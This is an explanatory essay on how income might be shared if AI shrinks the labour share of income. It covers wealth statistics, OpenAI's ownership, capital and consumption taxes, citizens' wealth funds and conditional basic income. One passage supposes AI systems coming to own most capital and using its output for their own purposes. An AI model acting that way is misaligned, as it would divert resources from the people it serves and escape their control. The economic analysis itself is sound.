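The richest 1 per cent of American households held almost 32 per cent of all household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve, the most since the series began in 1989. The richest tenth held about 68 per cent and the poorer half 2.5 per cent. Much of the wealth in the middle is housing, which gives a family no claim on the profits of an AI company. The top tenth owned nearly 90 per cent of the shares and mutual funds held outside workplace pensions, and the bottom half owned about 1 per cent. The 70 per cent assumed in the worked example is therefore not extreme, at least for the United States.

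Britain is less unequal. The Office for National Statistics found that the richest tenth of households had 43 per cent of wealth in 2018–20 and the poorer half had 9 per cent. Surveys like this one miss many of the very rich. When Arun Advani, George Bangham and Jack Leslie added people from newspaper rich lists, their estimate of the top 1 per cent's share rose from 18 to 23 per cent.

The growth in wealth concentration is less certain than the book's readers in 2020 might have thought. Saez and Zucman estimated that the richest 0.1 per cent of Americans owned 22 per cent of the country's wealth in 2012, up from 7 per cent in 1978. Smith, Zidar and Zwick later used more realistic assumptions about the returns rich people earn and got about 15 per cent for 2016. That is still a large increase, but only about half the one Saez and Zucman found.

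Pensions change the picture, but less than people who point to them usually hope. In 2022, 58 per cent of American families owned some shares, often through a retirement account. Those families typically held about $52,000 in shares. A 4 per cent return on that is $2,080 a year, which isn't enough to replace a salary. In Britain, private pensions made up 42 per cent of household wealth in 2018–20, and the official figures above already include them.

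State pensions are the bigger omission. Sylvain Catherine, Max Miller and Natasha Sarin found that counting Social Security, the American state pension, as wealth leaves the richest people's share almost unchanged over three decades. For a retired couple, a promised income is worth about as much as the savings that would pay for it. But Social Security gets most of its money from a tax on wages. A worker who relies on it owns no share of the machines, and if the labour share fell by half, revenue from that tax would also halve relative to national income. Social Security can protect people from poverty in old age only as long as wages, or some new source of money, pay for it.

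Rich households also save more of their income and can buy into companies before ordinary investors get the chance. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel forecast extreme inequality once machines do the work and nothing limits this process.

### Who owns an AI company?

Richard Freeman argues in IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* that the effect of new machines on workers depends on who owns them. A single company can have several kinds of owner. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reorganised in October 2025, its charitable foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. Investment since then has changed these shares.

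If the company had paid out $100 in profit on those terms, the foundation would have received $26, which it must use for charitable purposes. Microsoft's $27 would have belonged to its shareholders, including pension funds that invest for millions of ordinary workers. The other $47 would have gone to venture funds, large technology investors and staff, many of whom have become rich from their shares. In reality, the company was spending more than it earned, much of it on chips and computing, so the income was going to its suppliers.

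Control of the company is divided differently from its profit. The foundation appoints the directors and can remove them, although about three quarters of the profit would go to others. A nurse whose pension fund holds Microsoft shares would get a few cents of the $27 but no say, because the fund's managers cast the votes. So spreading the income from AI more widely would not, by itself, give the people who receive it any control over the companies that produce it.

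## What could share out income if wages did not?

Susskind told Carlsson-Szlezak that the state is the "only feasible mechanism" for replacing the labour market. Markets pay people for what they own, so somebody with no savings whose skills have lost their value has nothing to sell. Today's welfare systems were not designed to replace wages. According to *A brave new workless world*, strategy+business' review of the book, they exist to nudge people back into work, which is little use when there is not enough work.

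Susskind calls his alternative the Big State. It would share out income but leave production to markets because, as he told Fitch, central planning in the twentieth century was no match for "the productive chaos of free markets". It would tax the people who gain from technology, own capital on behalf of its citizens, and strengthen workers' bargaining power for as long as there is work.

In the paperback preface to *A World Without Work*, written in September 2020, Susskind describes the pandemic as a "frightening preview" of the problem. Millions of people lost their jobs and incomes almost overnight, and governments stepped in. Britain's scheme at one stage supported 9.6 million people, over a third of the country's employees, and covered up to 80 per cent of their pay. Susskind concludes that there is no credible alternative to the Big State.

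The pandemic showed that a rich country can replace wages within weeks, but it is weaker evidence that a country can do so permanently. Most of the workers who received support had jobs to go back to. Governments borrowed the money, but a permanent scheme would need a permanent source of income. Output also collapsed, whereas in the distribution problem there is plenty to share.

### Taxing the people who gain

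Susskind would raise taxes on anyone whose capital keeps its value, which includes highly paid workers with scarce skills as well as owners of shares and machines. But taxes on pay raise less as the labour share falls. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate that a tax on labour can raise at most s/(1 + εs) of output, where s is the labour share and ε measures how much people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum drops from 46 per cent of output to 26 per cent as the labour share falls from 60 to 30 per cent. Raising those amounts would take tax rates of 77 and 87 per cent respectively, which no government is likely to try.

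Governments tax income from capital more lightly than income from labour. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, in *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, put the American tax rate on capital income more than 40 per cent below the rate on income generally. They compare a scenario in which the gains from AI go to the best-off fifth of households with one in which AI raises growth by twice as much but all the gains go to capital. Federal debt after thirty years is the same in both, because the lower tax rate offsets the benefit of faster growth.

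Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. Such a tax doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend their money now or later. If the government hands out the revenue in equal payments, people who spend less than average receive more than they pay in tax. A consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent would raise as much as all American taxes do now, before paying for anything new. The tax would stop working if AI systems came to own most capital and used the output for their own purposes, because little of that output would reach human consumers. In that more speculative world, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the systems' capital directly, at perhaps 4 per cent a year.

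Trammell and Patel want to tax capital much sooner. When rich people buy more machines today, there are fewer workers to operate each one, so profits per machine fall and wages rise. This limits inequality, but the effect disappears once machines need no workers. Suppose one family's wealth grows by 6 per cent a year, because it saves most of its income and has access to the best investments, while another's grows by 3 per cent. Over fifty years the ratio of the first fortune to the second roughly quadruples, and in a fully automated economy the second family can't catch up by working. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality.

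The tax would have to be global because owners can build their next factory elsewhere. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and owners put all their new investment in the country with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as its rival in around a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent, this takes less than a year. Countries with no AI companies may have little capital to tax. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* proposes a global dividend for this reason, but nobody has the power to collect the money for it.

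In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) thinks Trammell and Patel are too quick to assume a world without wages. Capital's share of income might rise to 70 or 80 per cent and stop there. Fast progress also makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return, capital can keep growing without limit only if new machines earn 33 per cent a year, however many already exist.

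Albrecht argues that as long as people still earn wages, a tax on capital will reduce them. Suppose savers insist on 4 per cent after tax and the government takes half of all capital income. Investment will fall until machines earn 8 per cent before tax. Workers will then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages will fall. A global tax would not prevent this, because owners can spend their money instead of investing it. In this model, workers lose more in wages than the tax raises, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue.

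This depends on savers refusing to accept less than 4 per cent. Someone with $50 billion would struggle to spend it and might keep investing at 2 per cent, in which case more of the tax would fall on the owner. The dispute therefore depends at least as much on how the very rich respond to lower returns as on how good machines become.

The two sides are closer on consumption taxes. Albrecht notes that governments could tax consumption or land instead. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax would be efficient in a fully automated economy. That tax looks better if the aim is only to share income, but they still want to tax capital because a consumption tax takes nothing from a fortune until someone spends it, and so leaves the same people in control of the machines.

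### A fund that owns capital for everyone

Susskind proposes spreading ownership through a Citizens' Wealth Fund, in which the state would hold capital for its citizens. He compares it to mass education, through which governments have tried for a century to give everyone some human capital. He thinks they now need to do the same with traditional capital.

Such a fund would have to own a large share of all capital. Suppose national income is 100 and the labour share falls from 60 to 30 per cent while income per head stays the same. Workers lose 30, and capital income rises from 40 to 70. To replace the lost wages, the fund must own 30/70, or about 43 per cent, of all capital. If 15 of the 70 goes on replacing worn-out machines and buildings, 55 is left, and the fund must own 30/55, or about 55 per cent.

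Growth makes the task easier. If output rises by half, workers are only 15 short and capital income is 105, so a fund owning 14 per cent of capital could make up the difference. If output doubles, workers can maintain their old standard of living without a fund, although their incomes will have fallen far behind the owners'.

Norway has the best-known fund of this kind, worth $1.8 trillion in October 2025 according to Berggruen and Gardels in *Universal Basic Capital*. That is about $320,000 for every Norwegian, or roughly three and a half times the country's annual output. Norway's guideline is to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year, which is about $9,600 a person, or a tenth of output. So even this fund could replace only about a third of the wages lost in the example. Norwegians don't receive the money as cash. It pays for public services, as Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling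 the capital after AGI*.

Alaska does pay its residents directly, but much less. Its fund was worth about $60 billion when Susskind discussed it in 2020 and more than $80 billion by 2025. The 2025 dividend was $1,000 a person, or $4,000 for a family of four.

Both places had oil, but most countries would have to save instead. At Norway's rate of spending, a fund that paid out 30 per cent of national income would need to be worth ten years' income. Suppose a government saves 2 per cent of national income every year, reinvests all the returns, and earns two percentage points more than the economy's growth rate. It would take about 35 years to build a fund worth one year's income and about 120 years to build one worth ten. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) considers a smaller payout, a basic income worth 11 per cent of output. AI would have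 to be five or six times as productive as existing automation for its profits to fund that without new taxes.

Korinek and Lockwood argue that a smaller fund could still be useful as insurance. If AI disappoints, the fund earns an ordinary return and people still have their wages. If AI replaces a lot of labour, the fund's shares should rise in value just as revenue from taxing wages falls. Dynan and colleagues suggest that the government start with modest purchases of shares and buy more if the need grows. However, this insurance is cheapest before other investors expect AI to raise share values, and by late 2026 many already did.

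### Shares or cash for individuals

Berggruen and Gardels would rather give people capital of their own. They argue that a basic income redistributes money after it has been earned and leaves ownership as unequal as before, while "universal basic capital" gives everyone a share of the returns from the start. Their essay appeared in *The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2*, a December 2025 collection of 21 essays on the economics of very capable AI. Susskind edited the collection with Korinek and three others (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

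Berggruen and Gardels's best example is Australia, where compulsory retirement saving has built up nearly $4.2 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. But the contributions come out of workers' pay, so this method fails in the situation Susskind worries about. They acknowledge that a fund for a world with few jobs needs another source of money. One of their suggestions is a 1 per cent tax on what large companies earn in California from activities that depend on users' data. On 2021 figures, it would have raised $434 million a year, or about $11 for each Californian.

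Schemes that give capital to children are also small. The Trump Accounts that Congress created in 2025 start eligible American children with $1,000, which would grow to about $2,400 in today's money after 18 years at 5 per cent above inflation. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, which will be much easier for richer ones. The accounts may get people used to owning shares, but they are too small to replace wages.

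In *Resilient by Design*, another essay in the volume, Marinescu (2025) proposes running two programmes at once to prepare for different futures. The first would give workers who lose their jobs to AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining, and insurance that tops up their pay if they have to take a worse job. The second would pay everyone a small "digital dividend", funded by a tax on the digital sector. The first programme suits frictional unemployment. If the unemployment turned out to be structural, the government could expand the second, and it would already have a way to pay everyone.

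### The contribution problem

Susskind thinks that handing out money would still leave what he calls the contribution problem, which is that people need to feel that everyone gives something back. Most adults now do this by working and paying taxes, and society expects those who can work but don't to look for a job. A universal basic income, paid to everyone without conditions, would share out income but do nothing to maintain this sense of fairness. Susskind quotes the philosopher Jon Elster's objection that "it is unfair for able-bodied people to live off the labor of others".

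He therefore prefers a conditional basic income, which people would receive in return for unpaid activities that their community values. About 15 million people in Britain volunteer regularly, half as many as do paid work, and Susskind cites an estimate that their efforts are worth £50 billion a year. That is about £3,300 each. To earn a living income at that rate, people would have to do several times as much work as today's volunteers do.

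Elster's objection is strongest while some people still work and their taxes support the rest. It weakens if machines produce most of the income, because then hardly anyone is living off another person's labour. Alaska's dividend has no work requirement, and residents generally see it as their share of the state's oil wealth. Berggruen and Gardels also expect shared ownership to increase solidarity. A Citizens' Wealth Fund might solve part of the contribution problem without any conditions. But nobody can live on Alaska's $1,000 a year, so it doesn't show how people would feel about neighbours who never worked.

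Conditions also require somebody to decide what counts. Carlsson-Szlezak objected that duties set by a community differ from volunteering, because other people would be deciding what is meaningful. Susskind accepted that people would control only part of their spare time and that the community would direct the rest. That leaves open who would decide on the community's behalf. A town council, for example, might approve of coaching football but not of writing novels or campaigning against the council.

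Checking would be expensive too. If one official could keep track of 200 people, 20 million recipients would need 100,000 officials. Much of the most valuable activity, such as looking after a parent, also happens at home, where officials can't see it. The state could take people's word for it, but then the conditions would mean little. Strict checks would cut off some people who are too ill or disorganised to prove what they do, and these people often have nothing else to live on.

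Korinek and Lockwood cite a useful test from Korinek and Juelfs. Making payments conditional on work is worthwhile only if work does some good that people ignore when they choose for themselves, such as strengthening social ties or giving structure to their own days. Otherwise people are better off choosing freely whether to work. Susskind's claim about solidarity implies that contributing has this kind of benefit. His case for the benefit is plausible, but he doesn't show that it is large enough to justify the checks and mistakes that come with conditional payments.

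### Keeping wages useful for longer

Daron Acemoglu would rather preserve the role of wages in sharing out income. He argues that technology can develop in different directions and that governments should encourage tools that make workers more valuable. In 2020 he, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that American taxes took more than 25 per cent of labour income but only about 5 per cent of the income from equipment and software.

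Suppose a worker wants $40,000 after tax to do a job, and the owner of a machine that could do it wants $45,000. If the worker's income is taxed at 25 per cent and the owner's at 5 per cent, the worker costs the firm about $53,300 and the machine about $47,400. The firm chooses the machine, although the worker would be cheaper without the taxes. Equal tax rates would save this job, but not one that a machine could do for $10,000.

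Korinek and Lockwood describe a similar limit in work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Steering technology helps while labour is still valuable but becomes ineffective once labour has lost most of its value. Trammell and Patel go further and call it hopeless to try to keep workers indispensable for ever.

Bargaining power has the same weakness. Susskind expects workers to lose influence as demand for their labour falls, and he wants the state to support what the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called "countervailing power", the ability of other groups to stand up to large firms. Stronger unions could win workers more of the profit they help create, but they have little leverage over an employer who no longer needs their members. Both policies make the most sense during the long period of frictional unemployment that Susskind expects to come first.

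### Would the owners allow it?

Susskind treats the power of large technology companies mainly as a separate problem. He worries less about their profits than about their influence over liberty, democracy and social justice, and cites Facebook's role in the 2016 American election as an example. Competition authorities know how to study prices and market shares, but he doubts that they can deal with this influence, so he proposes a new body to oversee companies' political power.

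That power also threatens his plans for sharing income, since the people who would pay the most tax would have the most influence over whether it passed. Trammell and Ho set out the pessimistic case. Democracy and the welfare state grew up when industry needed large numbers of workers, who could stop production by striking. People without jobs can't do that. The history in Susskind's book is also discouraging, since the last two big falls in inequality followed the Black Death and the two world wars.

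Trammell and Ho reply that every rich country already supports many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. This is evidence that transfers can last, but pensioners are unusually well protected. They vote in large numbers, most of them paid taxes for decades, and nearly everyone hopes to draw a pension one day.

Ownership might give people more security than a promise of cash. People who rely on a basic income have only their votes to protect it. A state fund also has a shareholder's rights, and it collects its dividends even if a company moves abroad. People who own shares individually don't depend on the government to pass the money on, but they may sell them. Trammell and Ho even consider replacing the strike with switches that citizens could use to shut down some of the machines.

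Ordinary politics can still reduce what a state fund pays out. Since 2016 Alaska's politicians have paid smaller dividends than the old formula would have produced and spent much of the money on public services. Workers have the most influence over such decisions while employers still need their labour, which is a reason to start a fund decades before structural unemployment arrives, if it ever does.
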